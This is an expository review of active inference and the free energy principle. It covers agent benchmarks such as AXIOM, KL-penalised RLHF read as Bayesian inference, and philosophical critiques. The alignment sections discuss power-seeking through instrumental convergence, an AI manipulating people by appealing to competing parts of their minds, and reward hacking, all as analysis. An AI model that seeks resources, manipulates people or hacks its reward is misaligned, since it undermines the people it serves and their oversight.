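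Most of these agents took their goals from reinforcement learning. In *Scaling active inference* (Tschantz, Baltieri and colleagues, 2019), the agent treats the environment's reward as another observation and has preferences only over that observation. Because the test environments call for as much reward as possible, the researchers scored each plan by its expected reward instead of setting a preferred amount. This made the goal term the same as in reinforcement learning.

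Tschantz and colleagues tested exploration and performance separately. In the mountain-car problem, their agent visited a wider range of positions and speeds than a version without the information-gain term or a version that added random noise to its actions. The agent also learned two harder tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a simulated robot hop, with about a tenth as much experience as DDPG, a reinforcement learning method that doesn't model the environment. But they had removed the information-gain term for these tasks because the rewards already guided the agent well. The advantage therefore came from planning with a learned model, which many reinforcement learning agents also do. They concede that seeing such methods as active inference "by itself offers little practical benefit".

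### AXIOM and its ten games

*AXIOM* (Heins and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that learns to play simple video games without neural networks. The system groups the pixels on the screen into objects, sorts the objects into types by colour and shape, and describes their movement with a shared library of simple motions, such as falling and bouncing. It also learns which motion and reward are likely to come next, given what is nearby and what the player does.

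AXIOM adds an entry to its model when no existing entry explains what just happened. Every 500 frames, it tries to merge similar entries. After missing the ball in a few places, for example, it can merge the entries for those misses and predict that a ball reaching the bottom of the screen always costs points. To choose an action, it simulates many sequences of moves and picks the one with the lowest expected free energy, which is lower when a sequence is predicted to earn more reward and reveal more about how objects interact.

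The researchers compared AXIOM with BBF and DreamerV3, two reinforcement learning systems known for learning from little data. They wrote ten games with the help of a language model and gave each system 10,000 steps per game. The table gives the average total reward over ten runs.

| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −90 | −114 |
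| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −96 | −55 |

Heins and colleagues write that AXIOM matched or beat both rivals in every game. By these averages, it beat both in six games and tied with one in Aviate and Jump, but it did worse than both in Cross and Drive. Its lead in Gold and Hunt is very large. In the games where the rivals had seemed to learn nothing, their scores improved with more than 10,000 steps, so the result is about how fast the agents learn.

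The information term, which makes AXIOM curious, contributed little to this success. AXIOM scored higher without it in eight of the ten games, although most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The researchers explain that the term draws the agent towards informative situations in which it loses points. Merging entries mattered far more in some games. Without it, the score fell from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt. AXIOM therefore seems to succeed mainly because its model is built on the assumption that the world consists of objects moving in simple ways.

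The designers supplied that assumption, as Heins and colleagues acknowledge, and it suits these games unusually well. AXIOM's average rose in nine of the ten games when they also specified by hand how close two objects must be to interact, though they had to tune this distance for each game. They leave full Atari games and Minecraft to future work.

AXIOM has between 0.3 and 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. It updates its model in 18 milliseconds per step, but planning takes another 252 to 534 milliseconds. In total, it is faster than DreamerV3 (about 1,040 milliseconds) but slower than BBF (135 milliseconds), which doesn't plan.

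### Other recent agents

Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Active Inference*, judge that the theory has "not delivered major practical gains in state-of-the-art RL" and that earlier attempts mostly rediscovered known ways of rewarding exploration. Their method starts from distributional reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns the distribution of total rewards an action might lead to, rather than only the average. They add a network that groups similar situations together, and report substantial gains on a broad set of control tasks. Their objective contains the expected log-probability of the desired states and the entropy of the agent's actions, but no separate term for information gain. If the theory helped here, it was by suggesting how to organise what the agent perceives.

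Other work from 2026 shows that the test problems are still small. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* says that active inference is hard to scale to large environments. *JAXbounce* (Kaul, Klar and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier active inference agents had played Pong-like games mainly on grids as small as five by six. It offers a harder test in which a bat has to catch a falling ball, both move continuously, and the agent may see only a noisy image.

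Their agent has a goal of its own instead of a reward. The environment produces a collision signal that rises to about 0.5 when bat and ball meet exactly, and the goal distribution is a bell curve centred on 1. A bell-shaped goal can penalise results for being too good, but here the signal never reaches the centre, so a stronger signal is always better. In most of the experiments the agent again has no information term.

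Today's leading AI models are neural networks trained to predict enormous amounts of text and other data, and then trained further on reward. They write working software and answer questions on almost any subject. None of the active inference agents described here does anything comparable. Berndt and Shaw (2026) argue in *A neuro-inspired computational framework for AGI* that such models generalise mainly by matching statistical patterns, and that an agent which keeps updating a model of its world would adapt better. The agent they built to illustrate this moves a paddle in a simple version of Pong, and they concede that a designer still has to specify its preferences, priors and model structure.

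*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) makes a narrower case for robots in changing conditions. It argues that a single objective for perception, control and learning would replace separately designed parts, and that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has no principled way to treat its reward function as uncertain. An active inference agent can't treat its goal distribution as uncertain either, unless a modeller makes that distribution learnable. In the frozen lake task, some agents with learned preferences came to prefer the hole. The paper compares the two approaches conceptually but not experimentally.

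### A goal distribution in everyday use

Developers of language models often train towards a goal distribution without calling it one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which reply they prefer. The developers then train the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original model:

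J(π) = E[r(x)] − β KL[π ‖ π₀]

Here π₀ is the original model's probability distribution over replies x, π is the trained model's distribution (called the "policy" in this field), r is the reward and β is the penalty weight. Gottwald and Braun's trade-off between utility and deliberation has the same form, except that their β is the inverse of this one.

To find the best policy, define a target distribution π\*(x) = π₀(x) exp[r(x)/β] / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then

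J(π) = −β E[ln π(x) − ln π₀(x) − r(x)/β]

= −β E[ln π(x) − ln π\*(x) − ln Z]

= −β KL[π ‖ π\*] + β ln Z

The last term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π\*. The best policy is therefore π\*, the original model's distribution multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled, where β is the penalty weight. This is a product of two goals, one for text like the original model's and one for high reward, with β as the temperature of the reward goal. Neither goal encourages the model to seek information.

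Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The original model is the prior, the exponential of the reward is the evidence, and the target is the posterior. Suppose the original model gives reply A with probability 0.8 and reply B with probability 0.2, and the chance that a reader finds the reply inoffensive is 0.5 for A and 1 for B. If the reward is the logarithm of that chance and β is 1, multiplying each reply's probability by its chance gives 0.4 and 0.2, which scale to target probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. Bayes' rule gives the same probabilities for A and B when a reader has found the original model's reply inoffensive. At β = 0.5 the chances are squared, as if two independent readers had found the reply inoffensive, and A and B become equally likely.

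On this reading, a developer first decides what distribution they want and then finds a way to approximate it. They can train the model with a penalty, or leave the model unchanged and filter its replies. If the target excludes every reply with a swear word and keeps the others in their original proportions, discarding the replies that contain one produces exactly that target. A bad result can come from a badly chosen target or a poor approximation, and these problems need different fixes.

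The mathematics is older than this reading: researchers were already using such penalties in 2017, and the same derivation appears in control as inference. Korbak and colleagues mention active inference as a more general theory of the same kind, so active inference offers a way to understand the penalty but was not its source. The equivalence is still useful, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves it again for whole sequences of steps as part of a method that simulates reinforcement learning for black-box agents.

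### What the penalty does and does not prevent

Without a penalty, the best policy is to give the highest-scoring reply every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and stress that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Someone who asks a model for stories doesn't want the single best story over and over. Researchers have seen collapse reduce fluency and variety in translation, summarisation, dialogue and other tasks. With the penalty, two replies with the same reward keep the relative odds they had in the original model, so much of the variety survives.

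Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. Maximising reward without a divergence penalty causes collapse, while a related method that isn't equivalent to reward maximisation, because it minimises a different divergence, works about as well as the usual one. Developers can still treat the penalty as part of the reward, but then the reward for a reply changes whenever the model's own probabilities change. The argument explains well why the penalty matters, but it gives developers less practical help because it doesn't determine how large β should be. Korbak and colleagues also say that it doesn't yet explain some regularities seen in training.

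The penalty does not correct mistakes in the reward. Suppose the original model gives a helpful reply with probability 0.5, a dull one with probability 0.4999 and nonsense with probability 0.0001. The reward model scores them 1, 0 and, by mistake, 5. The formula gives the following targets.

| Penalty weight | Helpful | Dull | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
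| 0.25 | 0.0006 | below 0.0001 | 0.999 |
| No penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At a penalty weight of 1, training makes the model more helpful. As the penalty weakens, wrongly rewarded replies come to dominate, because an undeserved point of reward raises a reply's odds as much as a deserved one. A stronger penalty keeps nonsense rare but also preserves dull replies. The penalty also preserves any bias in the original model that the reward model doesn't penalise.

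Such mistakes are expected because the reward model only approximates what people want, and people disagree. In two studies that Korbak and colleagues cite, pairs of annotators agreed on the better text only 68% and 72% of the time. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports experimental evidence that, at the same distance from the original model, a penalty yields more of the measured reward but no more of what people want. It adds that stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance often has much the same effect.

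### Does minimising free energy mean seeking power?

Some writers have drawn conclusions from active inference about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. They support the claims below with arguments and offer no experiments, whereas developers have tried out the KL penalty many times.

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals will seek similar means, such as resources, knowledge and their own survival. Roman Leventov, who writes about AI alignment, equates it with minimising expected free energy. An agent that does this over an indefinite future can keep lowering its expected free energy by learning to predict further ahead and carry out its plans more reliably, whatever its preferences are.

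The comparison fits agents with long horizons and sharp goals, but not all agents. Suppose a robot's battery will work with probability 0.9, or 0.99 if the robot takes a spare from somebody else. A reward maximiser that wants a working battery takes the spare. Now suppose an active inference agent's goal distribution gives a working battery a probability of 0.9, and the agent will see for certain whether the battery works. Its risk (the KL divergence) is 0 without the spare and 0.07 with it, so it leaves the spare. With a goal of 0.99, the risks are 0.14 and 0, so it takes the spare. Whether the agent gathers resources depends on its goal distribution, which the theory does not specify and the designer must choose.

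Leventov also suggests placing people in an AI system's Markov blanket, so that the system can perceive the world only by talking to them. This resembles older proposals for an AI that only answers questions. The arrangement limits what the system can observe, but the system could still affect the world through the people it talks to.

### Shared models or shared goals?

In *Goal alignment without alignment on epistemology, ethics, and science is futile*, Leventov (2023) argues that alignment researchers pay too much attention to goals. Because an active inference agent replans after every step, the future states that look like its goals are only predictions that it may soon drop. In Leventov's view, people and AI systems should instead align their generative models, which include their methods of reasoning, scientific theories and beliefs about the facts. If all of these agreed, people and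 AI systems would arrive at the same plans.

The argument that a goal means little without a model is correct. Telling a system to make people happy does not specify what happiness is, how to recognise it or whether harm to other animals counts.

But agents that share a model can still come into conflict. One commenter asked Leventov to imagine two copies of the same agent in a place with resources for only one. Their models are identical, but they still have to compete. Leventov accepted this as a valid caveat. Most current models also keep the goal distribution separate from the agent's beliefs about the world, so two agents can agree on every fact and want different things. Leventov's version avoids this partly by counting ethics as a method of reasoning, which makes much of what people mean by shared goals part of the shared model.

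### Minds made of competing parts

Value learning is the attempt to infer what people want from what they do and say. Kulveit (2018), in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, describes a kind of mind whose values would be harder to infer. In this account, the brain is a hierarchy of predictive models into which evolution has inserted parts with their own goals. One part might track hunger and another social status, each producing an error signal when its variable is off target. Behaviour results from competition and bargaining among these parts.

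If this is right, a person's choices may not maximise any single utility function, just as the outcome of a negotiation may not reflect any one party's wishes. An AI system could get different answers by wording its questions to appeal to different parts of a person, which would give it a great deal of power to manipulate. A system that listened mainly to the part that explains and justifies a person's behaviour might learn social norms instead of what the person cares about. Beliefs and motives would also be hard to separate, because someone who strongly expects to fail may cause their own failure, and an observer could conclude that they wanted to fail.

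A commenter below the essay agreed with most of these conclusions but denied that they depend on active inference. Standard decision theory already allows different combinations of beliefs and values to explain the same choices, as in the example of Ana and Ben's levers. The commenter added that some versions of active inference reproduce expected utility maximisation exactly, so the theory as a whole does not predict that people's values will be hard to infer. If a mind does consist of several agents with their own utility functions, aligning an AI system with it might be manageable, provided there is a fair way to divide benefits among them.

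Kulveit replied with a probability of 0.95 for predictive processing as an account of perception, 0.8 for the idea of competing parts, 0.6 for active inference as a basic design principle of the brain, and only 0.1 for Friston's treatment of goals as a complete explanation. Kulveit was therefore more confident in competing parts than in active inference, which supports the commenter's view that the conclusions can hold without active inference.

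Kulveit also expected people to be biased towards actions that prove their own models right, even when this harms them. As a test, the commenter proposed giving an animal false feedback that it was doing badly at a task, then correcting the feedback. An animal that wanted above all to confirm its predictions might return to the position it had wrongly believed it was in, while one that wanted the reward would carry on. The commenter noted that an animal might also go back because it knew the rest of the route from there, so the experiment would need careful controls.

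### Does motivation depend on hardware?

Kiefer (2025) argues in *On the possibility of deep alignment* that AI systems on ordinary digital computers have no real motivation to align. In Kiefer's account, random physical fluctuations are part of how a living thing thinks and acts, and they let it explore, change its habits and even revise its own drives. A digital computer works only because its circuits suppress such fluctuations. Kiefer compares the computer to a sign made of burning letters, where the fire plays no part in choosing the message.

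Kiefer concludes from this that a digital agent has only the objective in its program to guide it, so a capable one will tend towards reward hacking, or earning reward in ways the designers did not intend. Good behaviour in such a system would be superficial, and people should not trust it. "Deep" alignment would require hardware whose physical randomness directly carries the system's beliefs and desires.

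Kiefer admits that, on this account, plankton are deeply aligned with human beings. A system can therefore be deeply aligned without having any particular human values, and an AI system on the right hardware might still have goals that are terrible for people. Living things also hack their own rewards, as in drug addiction, which Kiefer discusses. Researchers could test the hardware claim by running the same learning method on a digital computer and on a chip that uses physical noise, and counting how often each system exploits a flawed reward. If the rates were the same, the argument would lose its practical importance for alignment, even if Kiefer is right about what motivation is.

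## In what sense is the account normative?

A descriptive theory is about what happens, and a normative theory is about what would be correct or best. Writers on active inference use words such as "normative" and "optimal" when asking three different questions, about optimality, persistence and goals. Suppose a prisoner goes on hunger strike for a political cause. The question about optimality is whether fasting is the best choice, given what the prisoner believes and wants. The question about persistence is whether fasting will keep the prisoner alive. The question about goals is whether anyone ought to want a political victory more than food. Fasting could be the best choice given the prisoner's beliefs and goals even if it is fatal, and neither fact would settle whether those goals are right.

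### Optimal by what standard?

*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013) offers a "normative perspective" on economic decisions, meaning one based on Bayesian inference. The claim is about optimality, and Sajid and colleagues explain Bayes-optimal outcomes as those most coherent with an agent's prior beliefs, which in their scheme include its goal distribution. An agent can therefore fall short of this standard through bad inference or bad planning, but not because of its goals. For example, an agent on their frozen lake that has learned to prefer the hole behaves optimally when it walks straight into it.

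Expected free energy is open to dispute even as a standard of choice. An agent that minimises it will give up reward for information it can't use, and can violate the independence axiom. Someone who accepts expected-utility theory would call both mistakes. Calling them optimal presupposes that expected free energy is the right score, and researchers still disagree about how to derive it.

In *What is value*, Friston, Adams and Montague use "normative" to criticise theories that assume a value function without asking where it came from. They propose instead a hierarchy in which slower processes, up to natural selection, shape the prior beliefs that guide faster ones. This could explain why an animal has its goals, but it doesn't establish whether those goals are good.

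Some arguments infer that a system behaves optimally from the fact that it persists. In their 2020 synthesis, Da Costa and colleagues state that a system that reaches a steady state "will appear to behave in a Bayes optimal fashion". The loss function here is the surprisal of the system's states under the model that the system itself embodies, so the standard is how closely the system keeps to the states that are typical of it. A system can fail by this standard only by not reaching a steady state, whereas calling an agent's behaviour "optimal" normally implies that the agent could have done worse.

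The step from persistence to goals is similarly doubtful. In *The lure of free energy*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz questions the suggestion that organisms aim for the states in which their kind is usually found. In many insect species, nearly all offspring die very young, but they don't aim to die. Mating is rare in many species, but animals still seek it. Schwarz sees no reason why evolution would make organisms pursue what is common instead of what promotes fitness.

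### An argument from first principles

In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024) make the most direct attempt to derive the theory from physics. They call the free energy principle descriptive and active inference normative. They assume that the agent and its environment evolve together as a random process with countably many possible paths. They also assume that the agent is "precise", meaning that a sufficiently detailed description of the environment's whole path determines everything the agent senses and does. They defend the assumption of precision by pointing out that people are large enough to obey classical mechanics.

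Let a be the agent's future actions, s the path of the environment and o the observations, with everything conditional on what the agent has sensed and done so far. The rules of probability give

−ln P(a) = E[ln P(o | s, a) + ln P(s | a) − ln P(a | s, o) − ln P(s, o)]

where the average is over the paths and observations that would accompany those actions. If the agent is precise, s determines both o and a, so P(o | s, a) and P(a | s, o) are 1 and their logarithms vanish. This leaves

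−ln P(a) = E[ln P(s | a) − ln P(s, o)]

The right side has the form of an expected free energy if P(s, o | a) represents the agent's predictions and P(s, o) its preferences. On that reading, the agent is more likely to take actions with lower expected free energy.

The mathematics is sound, but P(s, o) is the probability of each course of events, taking into account what the agent will probably do, and nothing in the mathematics makes it a preference. Suppose a moth near a candle faces ten equally probable environmental paths, nine of which lead it into the flame. Its "preferences" give each path a probability of 0.1. If it flies into the flame, each of those nine paths has a probability of 1/9, so the expected free energy is ln(10/9), or 0.11. If it flies away, only one path is possible and the expected free energy is ln 10, or 2.30. These values are just the surprisals of the two actions,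 −ln 0.9 and −ln 0.1, which means the moth counts as preferring the flame because it usually flies there.

The argument therefore does not determine what an agent's goals are. In the paper's simulation the modeller specifies the preferences, and Da Costa and colleagues list being able to encode an agent's goals explicitly as an advantage. They also claim that any reinforcement learning agent meeting their assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some set of predictions and preferences. The moth example shows that this claim is true but weak, because the preferences are whatever makes the equation hold.

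The assumption of precision also makes the ambiguity term exactly zero, because the environment's path determines the observations and so leaves no uncertainty about them once it is known. The derivation therefore gives no reason to avoid ambiguity in the coarser models that agents use in practice, where observations remain uncertain. Da Costa and colleagues also leave out of the derivation the agent's own representations, which their algorithm depends on.

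They also credit active inference with a built-in caution about large losses. In their T-maze, one arm pays $1,000 per step and the other costs $1,000, and they write that the agent visits a cue first because entering an arm risks the loss. But the preferences they specify are symmetrical, with the gain as far above neutral as the loss is below it. An arm and the cue therefore have the same average log-preference and the same spread of predicted states, so their risk, measured as a KL divergence, is the same. To make the agent cautious, the modeller would have to weight the loss more heavily than the gain, the kind of adjustment the paper criticises in reward maximisation.

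### The dark room

The puzzle of why an agent that avoids surprisal doesn't stay in a dark, quiet room has led to a long debate about where goals come from. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents the puzzle as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Thornton, the information theorist, poses a dilemma. If surprise depends only on how often different sensations occur, the dark room is the best place to be. If it depends on how the agent interprets the world, and the theory allows any interpretation, the agent can avoid the room, but the hypothesis then seems true by definition.

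Friston again answers that surprise depends on the agent's model, and adds that evolution and experience have given most animals models in which they move about and eat. Suppose a person's model gives light a probability of 0.95 in any waking hour and darkness 0.05. In a dark room the input never changes, so its entropy is zero, but each hour there has a surprisal of 3.00 nats. In surroundings that match the model, the average is 0.20. For a cave animal with the opposite expectations, each hour in the dark room would have a surprisal of only 0.05, and such animals exist. Friston concludes that dark-room agents can exist only if they can exist, and calls the tautology deliberate. He compares the principle to adaptive fitness, which characterises living things but doesn't specify how to make them.

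Thornton illustrates the point with four camera robots filming a football match. All four minimise surprise, and all see a pink blob. The first assumes that images show solid objects in ordinary light, so it moves to sharpen the blob's edge and crashes into a barrier. The second expects images to consist of blobs and does nothing. The third expects fine texture everywhere, wanders off and settles in front of a tartan flag. The fourth understands football as people do, recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. One cannot predict any of this behaviour from the instruction to minimise surprise without specifying each robot's model.

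Clark answers that selection would narrow the choice, because robots with unsuitable models would not last. But someone must still specify the robots' niche and the period over which to average their surprise, and Clark does not see how the principle supplies either. Friston says that each environment has one optimal inhabitant. Clark replies that many kinds of animal live in the same wood, and doubts that "optimal" means anything there. Friston suggests ranking them by the average surprise of their sensations. That would be a strange definition of being well adapted, because a grub in a rotting log would presumably rank above a fox.

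Sun and Firestone (2020) reopened the dark-room debate by objecting that people dance, ride rollercoasters, give to charity and read poetry, and sometimes seek surprise for its own sake. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark replied in *Controlled Optimism* that agents predict favourable outcomes, such as adequate blood sugar during a famine, and act to make those predictions come true. Seth et al. (2020) answered instead that leaving the dark room raises prediction error for a while but makes better predictions possible later.

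Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, imagine a "Homeostatic Room" with a drip and a thermostat that satisfy every bodily expectation. It seems unlikely that anyone would choose to stay there. Defenders of the account could add expectations about friends and hikes, but which predictions count as optimistic depends on what a person wants. An optimistic ascetic might predict a day of solitary meditation where someone else would predict a feast. On this view, the added expectations are goals that the defenders have renamed predictions. The prospect of better prediction later also doesn't explain why a dying patient would finally take a long-planned trip.

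This objection succeeds against the claim that minimising surprise can replace desires. It is less damaging to active inference as a way of modelling choice, because a reward maximiser also needs someone to specify its rewards. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes the dependence on preferences explicit. Minimising free energy only produces a good fit between beliefs and the world unless the agent has preferences, in which case it also seeks the conditions it prefers. For a bat, these might include the dark room.

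Adding expectations can also explain too much. *The Problems with Prediction* discusses Gershman and Daw's question of whether someone who has been poor all their life should refuse a winning lottery ticket because being rich would be so surprising. The proposed answer is that such a person has a deeper expectation of being fed and acquiring resources. That may be true, but a modeller could also explain a refusal by giving the expectation of poverty more weight.

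### The complete class theorem

The complete class theorem in statistics, which goes back to Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s, shows how far this flexibility extends. A rule for choosing on the basis of evidence is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every situation and better in some. Roughly, the theorem states that for every admissible rule there are prior beliefs that make it the best choice for a Bayesian.

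Suppose carrying an umbrella has a penalty of 1 point and getting wet has a penalty of 5. The forecast is right on 80% of wet days and 80% of dry days. There are four possible rules for using the forecast to decide whether to carry the umbrella.

| Rule | Average cost on a wet day | Average cost on a dry day | Best if the chance of rain before the forecast is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry | 1 | 1 | Above 50% |
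| Never carry | 5 | 0 | Below 6% |
| Follow the forecast | 1.8 | 0.2 | Between 6% and 50% |
| Do the opposite of the forecast | 4.2 | 0.8 | No value |

Doing the opposite of what the forecast suggests is inadmissible because following the forecast has a lower expected loss on both kinds of day. Each of the other rules is optimal for someone with suitable beliefs about the weather.

As with Ana and Ben's levers, different beliefs and goals can lead to the same choices. Someone who expects rain half the time and assigns getting wet a loss of 2 will follow the forecast. So will someone who expects rain one day in twenty and assigns getting wet a loss of 50. Doing the opposite of what the forecast suggests is optimal for someone who believes it is wrong 80% of the time. A modeller who can choose the whole generative model, not just the prior, can therefore make any of the four rules optimal.

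This makes the framework very general. *Canonical neural networks perform active inference* uses the theorem to argue that every network in a certain class implicitly performs active inference under some generative model. But this generality weakens active inference as an explanation, because almost any behaviour is optimal under some beliefs and goals. *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* applies the theorem to harmful behaviour and calls the result "Bayes optimal pathology", in which sound inference starts from a bad prior. Behaviour can therefore be optimal in the technical sense without being good for a person or likely to keep them alive.

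*Computational psychiatry* acknowledges that one could read the theorem as permission to invent a Bayesian story for any choice. It also suggests that a clinician could use the theorem to describe a patient by the prior beliefs under which the patient's behaviour would be ideal. To do this, the clinician must either know the patient's goals or change the situation to separate the goals from the beliefs.

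Fitting an agent's behaviour also doesn't show what goes on inside the agent. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) states the theorem in terms of the free energy principle and adds that whether the description suits a system's internal dynamics "cannot be answered", because an observer has to infer those dynamics from outside. The philosopher Colin Klein compares this to linguistics, where several theories of syntax can fit the same sentences even though some are wrong about how speakers produce them. Klein recommends looking at the brain's limits on space, speed and energy, which could rule out explanations that behaviour alone cannot.

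### Beliefs and desires

Van de Cruys and colleagues deny that there is an essential difference between beliefs, which in everyday psychology should change to fit the world, and desires, which lead people to change the world. In their account, a prediction held with high precision works like a goal because it drives action and changes little in response to evidence. A less precise prediction is revised more easily, so it works like a belief. A child who thinks of herself as brilliant at mathematics, then finds that she isn't, turns something like a goal into something like a belief. In a hunger striker, social or ideological expectations are temporarily more precise than the expectation of being fed.

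People often act to prevent what they predict, which is a difficulty for the account. In an example from Sun and Firestone, someone going out for the evening expects to drink too much and brings less cash to prevent it. If predictions drove action as the account describes, this person should drink more. Similarly, people who expect a stock-market crash don't usually try to cause one.

Giving the agent a separate goal distribution solves this problem. Suppose the person expects to drink too much with probability 0.8 when carrying plenty of cash and 0.2 when carrying a little. The table gives the KL divergence between the person's prediction and their goal, first when the goal is the same as their usual prediction and then when the goal is a 0.1 probability of drinking too much.

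| Goal | Plenty of cash | A little cash |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the usual prediction (0.8) | 0 | 0.83 |
| Separate from it (0.1) | 1.36 | 0.04 |

With one distribution for both purposes, the agent takes plenty of cash and fulfils its own gloomy prediction. With two, it takes a little.

Most current models of choice are of this kind. Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, address the worry that the equations contain no term called desire. They distinguish models of movement, which need no desires, from models of decision-making, in which preferred outcomes serve as desires. Schwarz, a critic, reaches a similar view, arguing that a person reaching for a slice of pizza has to represent both where it is and where it should end up, since an agent that already believed it was eating could hardly guide its hand to the plate. Schwarz finds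 the version with separate goals much more plausible, and much less revolutionary.

Separating preferences from predictions answers the objection, but the derivation from physics doesn't justify the goal distribution that the model then needs. In that derivation, the "preferences" are the average of the agent's predictions over everything it might do, weighted by how likely it is to do each thing. If a person predicts one thing and wants another, their preferences need not match this average.

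### A tautology or a modelling language?

In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023), Steven Byrnes accepts that the human cortex predicts its sensory input and learns from the errors, a claim that could be false. The free energy principle, in contrast, is true by definition of anything that maintains its bodily integrity, so whatever follows from the principle also follows directly from the fact that the thing maintains its bodily integrity. Byrnes accepts that tautologies can be useful. Noether's theorem, which links symmetries in physics to conserved quantities, is also a mathematical truth, but physicists who try to avoid it end up proving it again. However, he knows of no concrete claim about the brain's algorithms that is easier to explain with the free energy principle than without it.

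Byrnes's test case is a thermostat, which one can describe as a feedback controller or as a system that "predicts" a constant temperature and makes the prediction come true. If its spring is sticky, or two thermostats have to agree before the heater switches on, an engineer thinking about feedback can easily work out what happens, but Byrnes bets that someone thinking in terms of active inference would struggle. Calling the set point a prediction also hides what is special about a weather-forecasting computer, which actually produces a signal meant to match a future one.

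Another complaint is that perception and action pose different learning problems. When a sensory prediction fails, the brain finds out what it should have predicted, but a failed action doesn't reveal which action would have worked. Byrnes concludes that the brain must use at least partly different algorithms for the two, and that covering both with one equation obscures this.

Leventov's *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) argues that one can study two algorithms separately and still learn something from how they behave together. Leventov also thinks a general framework is useful for discussing future AI systems whose design is still unknown. He considers control theory an incomplete guide to brains and trained networks, which nobody designed part by part.

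Leventov's example of something hard to explain otherwise is DishBrain, a culture of neurons that received electrical feedback from a game of Pong and appeared to improve within minutes. A commenter thought the improvement looked slight, and Leventov admitted having only skimmed the paper. Leventov also granted that a form of reinforcement learning without external reward would describe the culture equally well. The example therefore does little to answer Byrnes's challenge.

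Leventov makes a more important concession about the theory's foundations, preferring to treat active inference as "merely inspired by" the free energy principle. On this view, active inference assumes that a system has goals and minimises expected free energy in pursuing them, and the principle does not explain where the goals come from or why the system would pursue them this way. Byrnes's charge of tautology then applies only to the principle, but the principle's certainty no longer extends to active inference.

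Leventov quotes a paper on "Bayesian mechanics" by Maxwell Ramstead and colleagues that describes how scientists use principles of this kind. Researchers use a principle to derive equations for a class of systems, then link the terms in those equations to things they can measure. Only then can they run a test, and it tests the model rather than the principle. The principle is in effect part of a modelling language, which is judged by what people can do with it. Byrnes applies much the same standard. When a commenter objected that Byrnes's complaints would also count against Hamiltonian mechanics, a general reformulation of classical physics, Byrnes replied that physicists keep needing it to solve practical problems.

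Defenders also compare the principle with natural selection, which also sounds tautological but supports a great deal of empirical biology. The comparison holds only if models based on the principle make risky predictions of their own. Sun and Firestone compare the principle with behaviourism. Nobody could falsify the concept of reinforcement, but the claim that reinforcement explains everything about the mind was falsifiable, and it failed. They think the claim that minimising prediction error explains everything can be tested in the same way.

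Van de Cruys and colleagues say that their account is highly testable because, once a researcher has specified an organism, its niche and its initial expectations, everything else it does must follow from minimising long-term prediction error. To test this, researchers would have to specify those expectations before observing the behaviour. In most of the tests on people, however, researchers estimated the goals from the same choices that the model was supposed to explain.
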